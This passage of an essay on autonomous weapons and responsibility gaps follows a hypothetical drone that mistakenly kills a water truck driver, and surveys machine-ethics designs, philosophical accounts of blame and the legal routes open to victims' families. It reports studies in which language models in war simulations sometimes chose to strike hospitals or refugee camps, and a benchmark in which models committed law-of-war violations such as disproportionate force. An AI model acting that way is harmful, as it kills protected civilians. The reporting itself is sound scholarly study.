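With 30 simulations per model, the only clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Six countries could make up to 252 choices in a simulation, so civilian strikes were at most a few percent of what any model did. In these strikes, the model chose a hospital or a refugee camp from a menu that named the target, whereas the water truck driver was killed by mistake. Drinkall used general-purpose models that are now old, and does not claim that versions adapted for military use would behave the same way.

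*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios and scored their compliance with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 percent, and the large open model Qwen3.5 scored 79.0 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a device in the field, scored 31.0 percent. Its low score is worrying because a drone with no radio link might have to run a small model on its own computer.

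Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent. Even the best models sometimes misjudged whether an attack with several objectives was proportionate. A model's refusal rate was unrelated to how lawfully it behaved when it did answer, so an army could not assume that a model that refused many requests was safe.

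### Written rules and learned values

If Arkin's governor allows an unlawful attack, an investigator can find the rule that permitted it, ask who wrote the rule and have it changed. A language model has no such rule, because it is a neural network that learned its behaviour from huge amounts of text and further training. Its score on 136 scenarios is evidence of how it will behave in the next one, but engineers cannot check that behaviour by reading a rule.

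Dennis and Fisher observe that people put up with a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained decision to violate their privacy. The driver's family would have even more reason to demand an explanation.

Learned values need not be completely opaque. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a program that learns from the judgements of professional ethicists and produces a principle that people can read. Its designers used it to help a care robot choose among six actions, a much simpler task than choosing targets. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a language model writes rules for robots, invents situations to test those rules and amends the rules to cover more cases. People can read the results, but if a neural network interprets the rules, they cannot be sure how it will apply them.

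### Can anyone write down moral judgement?

Some philosophers doubt that any set of written rules would be good enough. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make this case in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). In outline, they argue:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgement.
2. No list of rules, however long, can fully capture moral judgement.
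3. A machine can only follow such a list.
4. Therefore a machine cannot make these decisions as a good human would.

Suppose a water truck supplies a village and, on its way back, an enemy field kitchen. Programmers could write a rule for whether to attack it, then an exception for a kitchen that also feeds prisoners, and another for when the village well has run dry. People can often judge a new case without having a rule for it. Principles can also conflict. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a rescue robot that can reach either a large group or a small one. If numbers matter, it should go to the large group, but if everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, it should not decide by numbers alone. She asks how people can program values into machines when they have no consistent ethical theory themselves.

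One reply is that the laws of war are already written rules, which armies teach to soldiers with no training in philosophy. Having written rules helps with the rule against attacking hospitals, but it helps less with the rule against "excessive" harm to civilians, because whoever applies that rule must judge what counts as excessive. Arkin's prototype replaced that judgement with its ranking from 1 to 5.

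A better reply is that the machine need not handle every case. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes measuring the ethical principles that can be quantified and leaving the rest for the commander to assess before choosing a plan. A drone that cannot reach its commander could hold its fire in doubtful cases. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, objects that the governor's limited set of rules might block many lawful attacks. That would make the weapon less useful, but it is the safer kind of error for civilians. Holding fire in doubtful cases would not have helped the driver of the water truck, because the software did not flag him as a doubtful case.

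The third premise also looks weaker than it did in 2015, because language models learn from examples and don't need a complete list of rules. But nobody can inspect what these models have learned. An army may have to choose between rules that it can read but that don't cover every case, and learned values that may cover more cases but that it can check only by testing.

If the objection succeeds, some coded rules will give the wrong answer, but someone may still be responsible for using the weapon despite that known risk.

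### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another objection, which would apply even to a machine that always chose the right target. They imagine a racist who hates the people of a neighbouring country. When that country invades his own, he enlists and kills many of its soldiers, always within the laws of war. They think there is something morally wrong with what he does, even though his country's cause is just, because he kills out of hatred. They also imagine a soldier who is unmoved by the harm he causes. A machine is more like this second soldier, because it cannot treat a person's death as a reason to hold back, even if its code makes it hold back at the right moments.

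The usual reply is that armies and courts rarely examine why soldiers fight. Some fight for pay and others to impress their friends, and nobody calls them war criminals if they attack only lawful targets and take proper care. Defenders of the objection could answer that motives may matter even when they are hard to discover, and that a decent army would dismiss the racist soldier if it knew about him. But it would do so partly for fear that he would one day shoot a prisoner, and that fear would be weaker with a machine that had a long record of sparing prisoners.

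The commander's own reasons also count if the drone is only his means of stopping supplies, but they apply only to military trucks. After the strike on the water truck, the governor's log might record that the score was above the limit, that no prohibition applied and that one obligation did. That would explain the driver's death but not justify it. His family would have to ask the people who chose the limit and the obligation to justify the risk.

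### Who answers for the errors that remain?

Programming ethics into a weapon means that other people make the decisions, and make them earlier. A soldier at the roadside would have judged the truck when it appeared. With the governor, a planner set the 0.95 limit weeks earlier, a lawyer listed the prohibitions, and an officer ranked the trucks as targets. Arkin describes autonomy as delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed. Arkin and colleagues accept that if a robot follows explicit rules, responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it, because they controlled its beliefs. The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further and treats the machine's apparent decisions as the programmers' own.

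Some of these choices are easy to overlook. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes shaping a machine's decisions through constraints and preferences, which would require designers and soldiers to work closely together. It gives the hypothetical example of a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant unless someone tells it otherwise. If the enemy learned to identify sergeants by their vehicles, it could be hard to establish who had chosen that preference, or whether anyone had.

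Coded rules can make it easier to find who was at fault when someone was careless. If the lawyer left hospitals off the list, she is to blame for an attack that the missing rule would have stopped. If the planner chose 0.95 without looking at any test results, he was negligent. But if everyone chose carefully and the drone still killed the driver, his family has nobody to blame, even with the governor installed. Simpson and Müller's gap remains, though it covers fewer deaths.

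The governor does not by itself make anyone answerable. Suppose one army installs it but keeps no record of who wrote the rules or approved the mission. Another uses drones without a governor, but a named officer must approve each patrol and explain every civilian death to an outside inquiry. The first army may kill fewer civilians, but the family of someone killed by the second will know whom to ask. The advisor comes closer to telling families whom to ask, and it would work equally well on a drone with no ethical rules.

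Showing the operator the weapon's obligations and prohibitions would work less well with a language model, because there would be no full list to show. She could accept a weapon that had scored 92 percent on a test, but she would not know which situations it had failed. The company that trained the model might not know either, though it would be in a better position to find out.

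## Are the people who build and deploy the weapon responsible anyway?

Suppose everyone who worked on the water truck drone took due care. The programmer chose the training images well, the tester tried thousands of civilian trucks, and the commander had a good reason to patrol the road and checked how many civilians used it. The drone still misclassified the water truck as military and killed the driver. Simpson and Müller would say nobody is to blame for his death.

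Several philosophers hold that people stay responsible for what their weapons do, however the software works. If they are right, there is no gap in responsibility for better software to close. But they use "responsible" in different senses. Some mean that people are blameworthy, some that they are answerable, and others that they have a duty to repair, meaning a moral duty to apologise, help the victim's family and try to prevent another such death. A person can have that duty without having done anything wrong.

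### Does the drone decide anything?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, separates two kinds of objection to these weapons. Worries that they will spread, or that governments will abuse them, depend on circumstances. The responsibility gap is supposed to make the weapons wrong in principle, and he denies that it does. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, from 2018, he argues that critics such as Sparrow imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them, which he considers incoherent. He sees only two possibilities:

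- The weapon is a genuine agent. In that case it is responsible for what it decides, and it also has rights or interests.
- The weapon is a human institution in physical form. In that case its actions raise the same problem as anything else that many people bring about together.

An army might give checkpoint guards a written rule to fire on any lorry that does not stop. If they shot a driver whose brakes had failed, people would ask who wrote the rule, who approved it and who carried it out. Nobody would say that the rule had decided to kill him. If Robillard is right, people should ask the same questions about the drone's software.

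This fits the water truck drone well, since nothing suggests that its classifier has aims of its own. It also removes Sparrow's reason for excusing the commander, which was that the machine's choice came between the commander and the death. However, Robillard's two possibilities may not cover every case. A guard dog chooses whom to bite, at least in some sense, yet it is neither morally responsible nor an institution. Sparrow intends his child soldiers as another such case. But whoever lets the dog loose or arms the child is still responsible, so such a machine would not help Sparrow's argument much.

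Robillard's argument shows whose act the strike was, and so who should answer for it, but it doesn't give the driver's family anyone to blame, because many people can together cause a death that none of them could reasonably have prevented. A court that found the programmer at fault just because the strike was her act would punish her for a mistake that careful testing had not revealed.

### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

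If the strike was the act of many people, there must be some way to divide responsibility among them. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already have one. A military hierarchy spreads decisions over several levels and limits the freedom of the people at each. If an autonomous weapon operates within this hierarchy, he argues, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for what it does.

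For the water truck, this would produce a list of people and their decisions. A minister allowed the army to use such drones, a general sent them to this front, and the commander chose the road and the hours. Each could explain his own decision to the driver's family, which is a form of answerability. The list would also help show how much of the blame belonged to anyone who had been careless, but if all of them were careful, there is no blame to divide.

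Rank is also a poor guide to fault. A general can ask for any report he likes, but the sergeant who launches the drone every morning may know more about its mistakes, and reports tend to lose details on their way up. Blaming the general simply because he was in charge might mean blaming him for a risk he had no way of knowing about. The law of command responsibility reduces this danger by making liability depend on what a superior knew or should have known.

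### Killing together

Miller (2025) argues that responsibility can be collective even though only individuals bear it. In his account, people act jointly if each intentionally does his own part, each correctly believes that they will achieve some end together, and each has that end only because the others have it too. Each is then responsible for his own part and jointly responsible with the others for the outcome.

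Miller's example is a drone strike with a human crew. A soldier sees a man digging and reports that he is planting a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts confirm that it is a bomb, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. The killing required all of them, and Miller holds them jointly responsible for it. If software did the analysts' work, only the people would be responsible, because software could not share the crew's purpose or recognise a moral reason.

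Miller also mentions a case similar to the water truck case, in which an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and destroys it before anyone can intervene. He says that leaders are responsible if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable the weapon was and deployed it without proper precautions. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. This convincingly explains responsibility for recklessness, but the people in the water truck case were not reckless. Miller could still call them responsible, because he distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness and liability. They would then be jointly answerable, but none of them would deserve punishment.

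Joint responsibility is weaker for people further removed from the attack. The commander and the crew who launched the drone shared the aim of stopping military trucks on the road. A programmer who trained the classifier three years earlier, for any army that wanted to buy it, may not have shared that aim or even heard of the road.

Miller thinks that armies can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's jobs. An army could give an officer the duty of watching the drone's camera and stopping bad strikes, and she would be responsible if she failed to. This works only if she can see what is happening and has time to act, and Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override. He would not have let the army use the water truck drone if it had no radio link.

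### Responsibility by design

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), written at the United States Naval Academy, goes further than redesigning posts. It proposes that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to him. It separates criminal punishment, compensation, damage to a career and public disapproval, so that different people can bear different consequences. For example, the company that designed the weapon might compensate the victims, while the commander's career might suffer.

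The philosopher John Rawls suggested a way to find a fair arrangement, in which people would choose the rules without knowing which position they were going to occupy. They would reject rules that protected generals and executives, because they might turn out to be a young lieutenant, and rules under which the lieutenant answered for nothing, because they might turn out to be an executive.

These rules could give the driver's family compensation and an explanation even if nobody was at fault, but they could also deny a careful commander a promotion over a mistake he could not have prevented. More care would not have saved this driver, which weakens the possible defence that the rules encourage everyone to be more careful. In the article's examples, the people choosing the rules might turn out to be officers, politicians or executives. If they might also turn out to be the driver of the water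 truck, they would want generous compensation and a full explanation, and neither requires the army to ruin a careful officer's career.

The article ends with a reason to look beyond the commander. Its author, who teaches ethics to future officers, has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. These simulations influence which weapons the officers will have, yet they contain no civilians. If the water truck drone came out of such a process, investigators might find that not everyone had taken due care after all.

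### The officer who accepts it in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility. He would agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever the robots do, even if nothing but this agreement linked him to their actions. In return, he would enjoy the prestige of his office.

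Arkin's responsibility advisor also required consent in advance, but from an operator, who might find it hard to refuse. A senior officer is freer to turn down a post and gets something in return for accepting it. After the strike on the water truck, the family would know to question that officer, who could not excuse himself by saying that the drone had surprised him too.

The officer's agreement can create duties, but it cannot make him guilty. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend cannot, but he is not the one who wasted the money. Similarly, an officer can take on a duty to explain the driver's death, pay the driver's family or resign. If a court sent him to prison for the death, it would be punishing him for something he did not control. That would be less unfair than punishing a commander who never agreed to it, but few people would let a man volunteer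 to go to prison for a crime he did not commit.

### The moral gambit

*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) describes and criticises a similar proposal with stricter conditions, made by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They want the individuals who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon to accept moral responsibility for its unpredictable effects as well as its intended ones. They call this a "moral gambit", because these individuals hope that nothing will go wrong but accept responsibility if it does.

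Taddeo and Blanchard set conditions for taking the gambit. The weapon's workings must be understandable, and the people who decide to use it must understand them. Each use must have an analysis of risks and benefits, and there must be audits and a procedure for correcting mistakes. Even then, they would allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so they would not accept it for the water truck drone, which attacks trucks with people in them.

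They intend the commander to be blamed if the gambit fails, but it is hard to see how acceptance alone could justify this. Whether he deserves blame still depends on whether the risk was worth taking and how carefully he took it. Acceptance adds a promise to explain the death and repair what he can, and makes it harder for him to claim afterwards that the risk was someone else's responsibility.

### Would an army hold him to it?

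Chomanski doubts that this promise would mean much in practice. He imagines Jay, a high-ranking official who takes the gamble and loses. Chomanski thinks Jay would probably face no consequences in the United States.

Chomanski's main example is a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack on its troops, then admitted in September that it had been a tragic mistake. In December it announced it would punish nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American investigations relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even when it might reflect badly on them.

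People chose the target in Kabul, so autonomous software cannot explain why no one was held accountable. The Pentagon's investigation found no violation of the law, so the case does not prove that guilty people escaped punishment. But it does show how little the families of the dead may get even when humans make every decision. Chomanski's evidence is mostly American, but an army with less press scrutiny would probably be no more willing to punish its own officers. He suspects that Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would face the same problem.

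He also worries that if armies did enforce the gambit, officers might refuse to use autonomous weapons even where these would save lives. He compares them to officials at the American drug regulator, who face blame for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, reviewers there were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

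A commander who expected punishment for every mistaken strike might likewise send soldiers instead of the drone, even if the soldiers would kill more civilians. This would harm civilians if the drones were safer. If nobody knew whether they were, some hesitation would do civilians no harm. In either case, the commander's fear of punishment is a reason to punish carelessness and not bad luck.

### The careful lorry driver

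In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that nobody may be to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, but argues that its designers and users must still take responsibility for the death. Goetze regards the usual remedies as workarounds for this responsibility gap. Strict liability can make a farmer pay for what his cows do to a neighbour's field, but it does not settle how to judge him morally. Professional codes can give engineers duties without explaining why engineers should have them. Machine ethics may make a weapon behave better, but a machine that follows rules has no moral understanding, so it still cannot be held responsible.

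Goetze turns instead to cases from ordinary life. In one, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. In another case, which Goetze borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a sober, alert and well-trained lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. The driver is not to blame, but his relation to the death differs from a bystander's, and people expect him to feel that difference.

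Goetze calls this relation "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where a person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The designers of an autonomous weapon choose its training data and decide when training is complete, and the people who deploy it determine what it will encounter. When the weapon wrongly kills someone, they should therefore do much of what a guilty person would have to do, including apologising, compensating the family if they can, and explaining what happened. The designers should also correct the system and review how they built it, or perhaps give up military work.

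This suits the water truck case better than the other proposals do, because the commander who took every precaution is in much the same position as the lorry driver. It makes the commander answerable and gives him a duty to repair the harm, without treating him as guilty. It doesn't call for punishment, although apologising and paying compensation may be a burden to him.

Goetze's account of who owes most is less convincing. Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger the more important the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. But then an engineer who cared deeply about her work would owe the driver's family more than a colleague who did the same job for the money. A better test would be how much each person shaped the drone and the patrol, and how much each could do to help. An army would still have to decide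 which of several hundred engineers should apologise, and Goetze admits that making amends may be difficult in wartime.

### Can a gap be harmless?

Other philosophers accept that sometimes nobody is responsible and ask why this should matter. Peter Königs takes this position in a 2022 article that Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes at length in order to attack it. Königs's case runs roughly as follows:

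1. The most persuasive worry about responsibility gaps is that people who cannot be held responsible will have no reason to prevent harm.
2. Anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led the machine to cause harm is still to blame.
3. A gap can therefore arise only when the harm was not due to carelessness or malice.
4. So people still have a reason to be careful, and the gaps that remain need not cause much concern.

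Huzeyfe Demirtas defends a similar view with the example of a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions, shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone. He says that she is not responsible for the death, and that a drone mistaking a civilian for a threat is no different from other cases in which things go wrong despite every precaution.

Champagne replies that the idea of a harmless responsibility gap is contradictory. A hurricane far out at sea that troubles nobody is not a calamity, and he thinks "responsibility gap" works like "calamity", so anyone who admits that a gap exists has admitted a problem. Königs anticipated this objection and says that if "gap" implies a problem, he will deny that there are any gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but the driver's family would still have nobody to blame.

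Champagne also argues that if being able to assign responsibility is good, being unable to must be bad. This does not follow when nobody has done wrong, just as the value of being able to put out fires does not make it bad to have no fire to put out. The inability is bad only if someone deserves blame and escapes it, or if the family also goes without an explanation and help.

His best point is about machines that are autonomous in a stronger sense, with something like free will. He compares them to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who may choose their own direction. He argues that investigators could not trace a killing by such a machine to anything its makers had done, so the threat of blame would no longer make the makers careful. But he also says that nobody has built such a machine yet, and that people can refuse to release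 one. An officer who fires such a gun takes a foolish risk, and people can blame him for that. The water truck drone, which misread an image, is much closer to Demirtas's arrow than to the revolver.

Königs's argument therefore holds for a drone like this one, provided that everyone took due care. Someone has to check that, so even when a gap in blame is harmless, there must be people who will explain what they did.

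### Letting the machine make tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes beyond Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. People may deceive themselves into thinking the choice is not tragic, delegate it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological consequences. Danaher thinks people could delegate such choices to autonomous machines with fewer drawbacks, but only if society accepts that nobody will be responsible for some of those choices.

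A truck carrying shells to guns that are bombarding a town might stop beside an occupied house. An officer who orders a strike on the truck may kill the people in the house, but if he holds back, the shells may kill people in the town. Either decision may trouble him for the rest of his life, and leaving it to a machine could spare him that.

The water truck is a different case because the drone's choice was not tragic. The right choice was not to fire, and the drone fired. If there was a tragic choice, the commander made it himself earlier, when he weighed the danger to drivers on the road against the danger of letting supplies through. Even where a machine does take over a tragic choice, the officer's dread of it may be useful, since an officer who expects to live with having caused a death has a strong reason to look for an alternative.

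Danaher's argument has interested people on the other side of the debate. A legal scholar who had written about the need to close accountability gaps, including those around autonomous weapons, gave it a delighted review in the online journal Jotwell because it made the scholar question their own assumptions.

### Where opinion stands

Philosophers still disagree about responsibility gaps. Champagne lists some who want people to accept responsibility before or after the harm, others who would treat robots as members of the moral community, and Daniel Tigard, who denies that there is a gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) examines how writers have defined the term, finds the concept defective, and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones: "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

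In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about resentment, gratitude and the other feelings people have in response to one another's conduct. That dispute is about which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible. They conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

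If responsibility comes from the practice of holding people responsible, an army and the public might reasonably agree to hold the careful commander responsible for the water truck, as the Naval Academy article proposes. If it depends instead on what he knew and controlled, no agreement can make him guilty. The army could still require him to explain the strike and help the driver's family, but punishing him would be unjust even if it made other commanders more careful.

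## Who answers in law when the weapon worked as designed?

A court has to decide a case under existing law, even if philosophers can leave the careful commander's responsibility open. Suppose again that the drone's software met its specification and everyone took due care, but the drone killed the driver of the water truck. His family might hope for a war crimes trial, a claim against the state that sent the drone, or a lawsuit against the company that built it.

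### What a war crimes court must prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out in Article 30 what must have been in an accused person's mind. Unless another provision sets a different standard, the court can convict him only if he acted with intent and knowledge:

- He meant to do what he did.
- He meant to cause the result, or was aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.
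- He knew the facts that make the act a crime, for instance that the people he attacked were civilians.

The most obvious charge over the water truck would be intentionally directing an attack against civilians. It would fail because the commander ordered the drone to attack military trucks and expected it to do so. It would also fail against a human soldier who made the same mistake. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank, and Bo, a researcher in international law, discusses this example in a reply to him.

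A known error rate complicates the case. If the drone mistakes 0.1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones, and 900 civilian trucks use the supply road, it has about a 59 percent chance of striking at least one. With 9,900 civilian trucks on the busy highway, the chance is above 99.99 percent. A commander who knew these figures would be practically certain that the drone would hit a civilian truck on the highway, though he could not know which one. A prosecutor could argue that he was aware of what would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that he never directed an attack at civilians, and that generals who send careful soldiers into battle face the same certainty. Bo writes that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, which favours the defence, but she expects the test to shift towards the risks that the weapon's user could foresee and understand.

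Lawyers usually read Article 30 as excluding recklessness. The ICC might therefore acquit even a commander who suspected that the drone often confused water trucks with fuel trucks. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough to convict when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. Armies can also discipline soldiers for simple carelessness. But if everyone took due care, a prosecutor would fail under any of these standards.

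### Why command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The court must first find that a subordinate committed a crime, which makes the rule hard to apply to a drone that acts on its own.

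*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2015), which shares its title with Goetze's article, explains why a machine cannot meet this condition. A crime consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A drone can kill a civilian, but it has no intentions, so it commits no crime for its commander to prevent. The rule could still apply if one of the commander's human subordinates used the drone to commit a crime, for example by deliberately retraining it to attack water trucks.

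Even if a court treated the drone as a subordinate, Human Rights Watch sees three more obstacles to holding the commander responsible. He might not know that an unlawful attack was coming, he might be unable to stop it, and he could not punish the machine afterwards. On the question of knowledge, Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same make. It should if the drones run identical software, because copies of a classifier will normally give the same image the same label, while two soldiers from the same unit may judge a truck differently.

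Legal sources disagree about how much a commander has to know. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, describes the rule in the Geneva Conventions' additional protocol as a negligence standard, and argues that it becomes harder to apply the less people supervise the machine. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, note that appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence in the Tihomir Blaškić case. They required that the commander actually had information available to him that put him on notice of crimes, and held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. Knowing that a weapon had a tested error rate of 0.1 percent might therefore not be enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a weapon that acts within seconds may give its commander no warning.

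Human Rights Watch concludes that an autonomous weapon could repeat the same unlawful act before any person had a duty to stop it. This is plausible for a drone that nobody tested, but a commander who has read a test report knows about the drone's mistakes before its first patrol. If the drone is a weapon, a court can also treat him as its user rather than its superior and ask directly what he intended and knew. Human Rights Watch considers this approach too, but argues that he probably did not foresee the civilian deaths. A court may well acquit him on that ground, but it would acquit an honestly mistaken gunner for the same reason.

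### The state needs no guilty soldier

A state can be responsible even if no court could convict anyone. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

The first is easy to show for an army's own drone. Malik and colleagues explain that Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, whether a soldier or a program carried out the strike. Article 8 concerns groups outside the state, though some writers rely instead on its demanding test of whether the state controlled the particular operation. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, likewise argues that a state answers for its forces' violations when machines carry them out. Even Human Rights Watch, whose accountability gap concerns individuals and companies, accepts that lawyers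 could assign responsibility to the state relatively easily.

The second condition is harder to meet when everyone was careful. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. An army that tested its classifier on thousands of trucks, counted the traffic and limited the patrol could argue that it had done this, and that the driver's death was a tragic mistake but not a violation. International lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can still breach the rule against attacking civilians. Kuwali suggests that a state's liability may in practice depend on whether it reviewed the weapon properly, supervised it and used it within predictable limits. Good verification records would then help the state defend itself.

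The driver's family would also need its own government to bring the claim, because international courts that hear disputes between states do not take cases from relatives. The government might prefer to trade the claim for something else.

### Suing the manufacturer

In ordinary life, a family might sue the company that made a dangerous machine. Product liability does not require proof of a crime, and in some cases it does not require proof of carelessness either. Human Rights Watch examined American law because the United States is a leading developer of autonomous technology and its law is unusually favorable to people who sue.

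American courts distinguish two main kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a failure to match the design, such as a steering wheel that seizes up. The family will find it very hard to show such a defect in the drone's code if engineers have proved that it meets its specification. A *design defect* is a foreseeable and unreasonable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. This fits the water truck better, since the family could argue that the manufacturer should have set a confidence limit of 0.98 or used a second camera. They would need experts to show that such a drone was feasible, and the government might withhold the technical details as state secrets.

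The manufacturer may be immune before any of this matters. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a fatal helicopter crash, the Supreme Court created a rule that protects contractors when the government chose the design. According to Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, the Court wanted to protect the government from paying indirectly for its own policy decisions. As Human Rights Watch sets it out, the rule has three conditions:

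1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A proof of correctness is nearly ideal evidence that the second condition is met. If the army approved the rule that the drone may fire at anything labelled "military truck", the manufacturer can show that the drone followed that rule when it killed the driver. Verification would make the company harder to sue. Under the third condition, however, a manufacturer that hid its drone's trouble with water trucks would lose this protection.

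American courts have extended a second protection to contractors, which covers combat and has blocked claims even by the families of American soldiers. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*, Letts (1993) dismissed a lawsuit over the accidental deaths of six Marines in the Gulf War. Human Rights Watch says a missile had targeted friendly forces by mistake.

### Iran Air Flight 655

One real case went through almost all of these routes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system, but people identified the aircraft and decided to fire.

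The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) opens with reviews of the inquiry by General George Crist, who headed the regional command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their reviews describe how the mistake developed in about seven minutes, while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats:

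1. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used.
2. A crew member picked up a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the operator had to move the search area by hand as the airliner flew on.
3. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.
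4. A second crew member reported that it was descending towards the ship. His own display would have shown it climbing.
5. The officer advising the captain passed this report on without checking the display in front of him.
6. The captain had less than a minute left to decide, and ordered the crew to fire.

Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft, and that identifying them was "still a matter for human judgment". But he also wanted engineers to improve the displays, including by adding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, because the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. In the terms used for the water truck, Aegis seems to have met its specification, while its displays suited a hurried crew badly. A proof that the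 software was correct would not have revealed the problem with the displays.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about blame. Crist sent the advising officer a letter of censure, which was not a formal punishment, for failing to make sure his information was accurate. He thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it had been decisive. Crowe wrote that there are no "flawless" operations in combat and that errors do not necessarily make anyone culpable. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci and Crowe said the mistakes did not result from negligence, and no officer or sailor faced discipline.

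Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, which he said had started the gunboat fight and allowed an airliner to fly into it. Everyone who reached these conclusions belonged to the department whose ship had fired on the airliner. A later American court opinion records that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters that morning, which Crowe's review omits from its account of the fight.

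### Why the families lost in court

Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently, and sued several companies for defects in the design of Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims. Judge Reinhardt, who wrote the opinion, rejected the argument that courts can never review military decisions. He noted that in 1900 the Supreme Court had ordered the return of two Spanish fishing boats that the navy had seized in wartime.

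The claim against the government failed because the United States lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but keeps its immunity for "combatant activities" in time of war. Reinhardt held that this exception applied even without a declared war. He gave three reasons for the exception. Congress did not want soldiers to hesitate in battle for fear of lawsuits. War has countless innocent victims, so it made little sense to compensate only the few harmed by American negligence. And he thought few Americans would want to punish their own servicemen for harming enemy civilians while defending themselves.

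He added that the result would have been the same if the crew had deliberately shot down the airliner for a military purpose. The result depended on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance".

The companies had no immunity of their own, but the court held that the same exception blocked the claims against them. Reinhardt wrote that during combat, nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the armed forces are firing at. The companies that supplied the weapons therefore didn't owe them one. The court never decided whether Aegis was badly designed, and the families would have lost even if they had proved that its software was full of errors.

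The part of this ruling that protects companies may not be settled. The *Brief for Respondents* (2025) in a Supreme Court case still cited *Koohi*.

### A payment without a verdict

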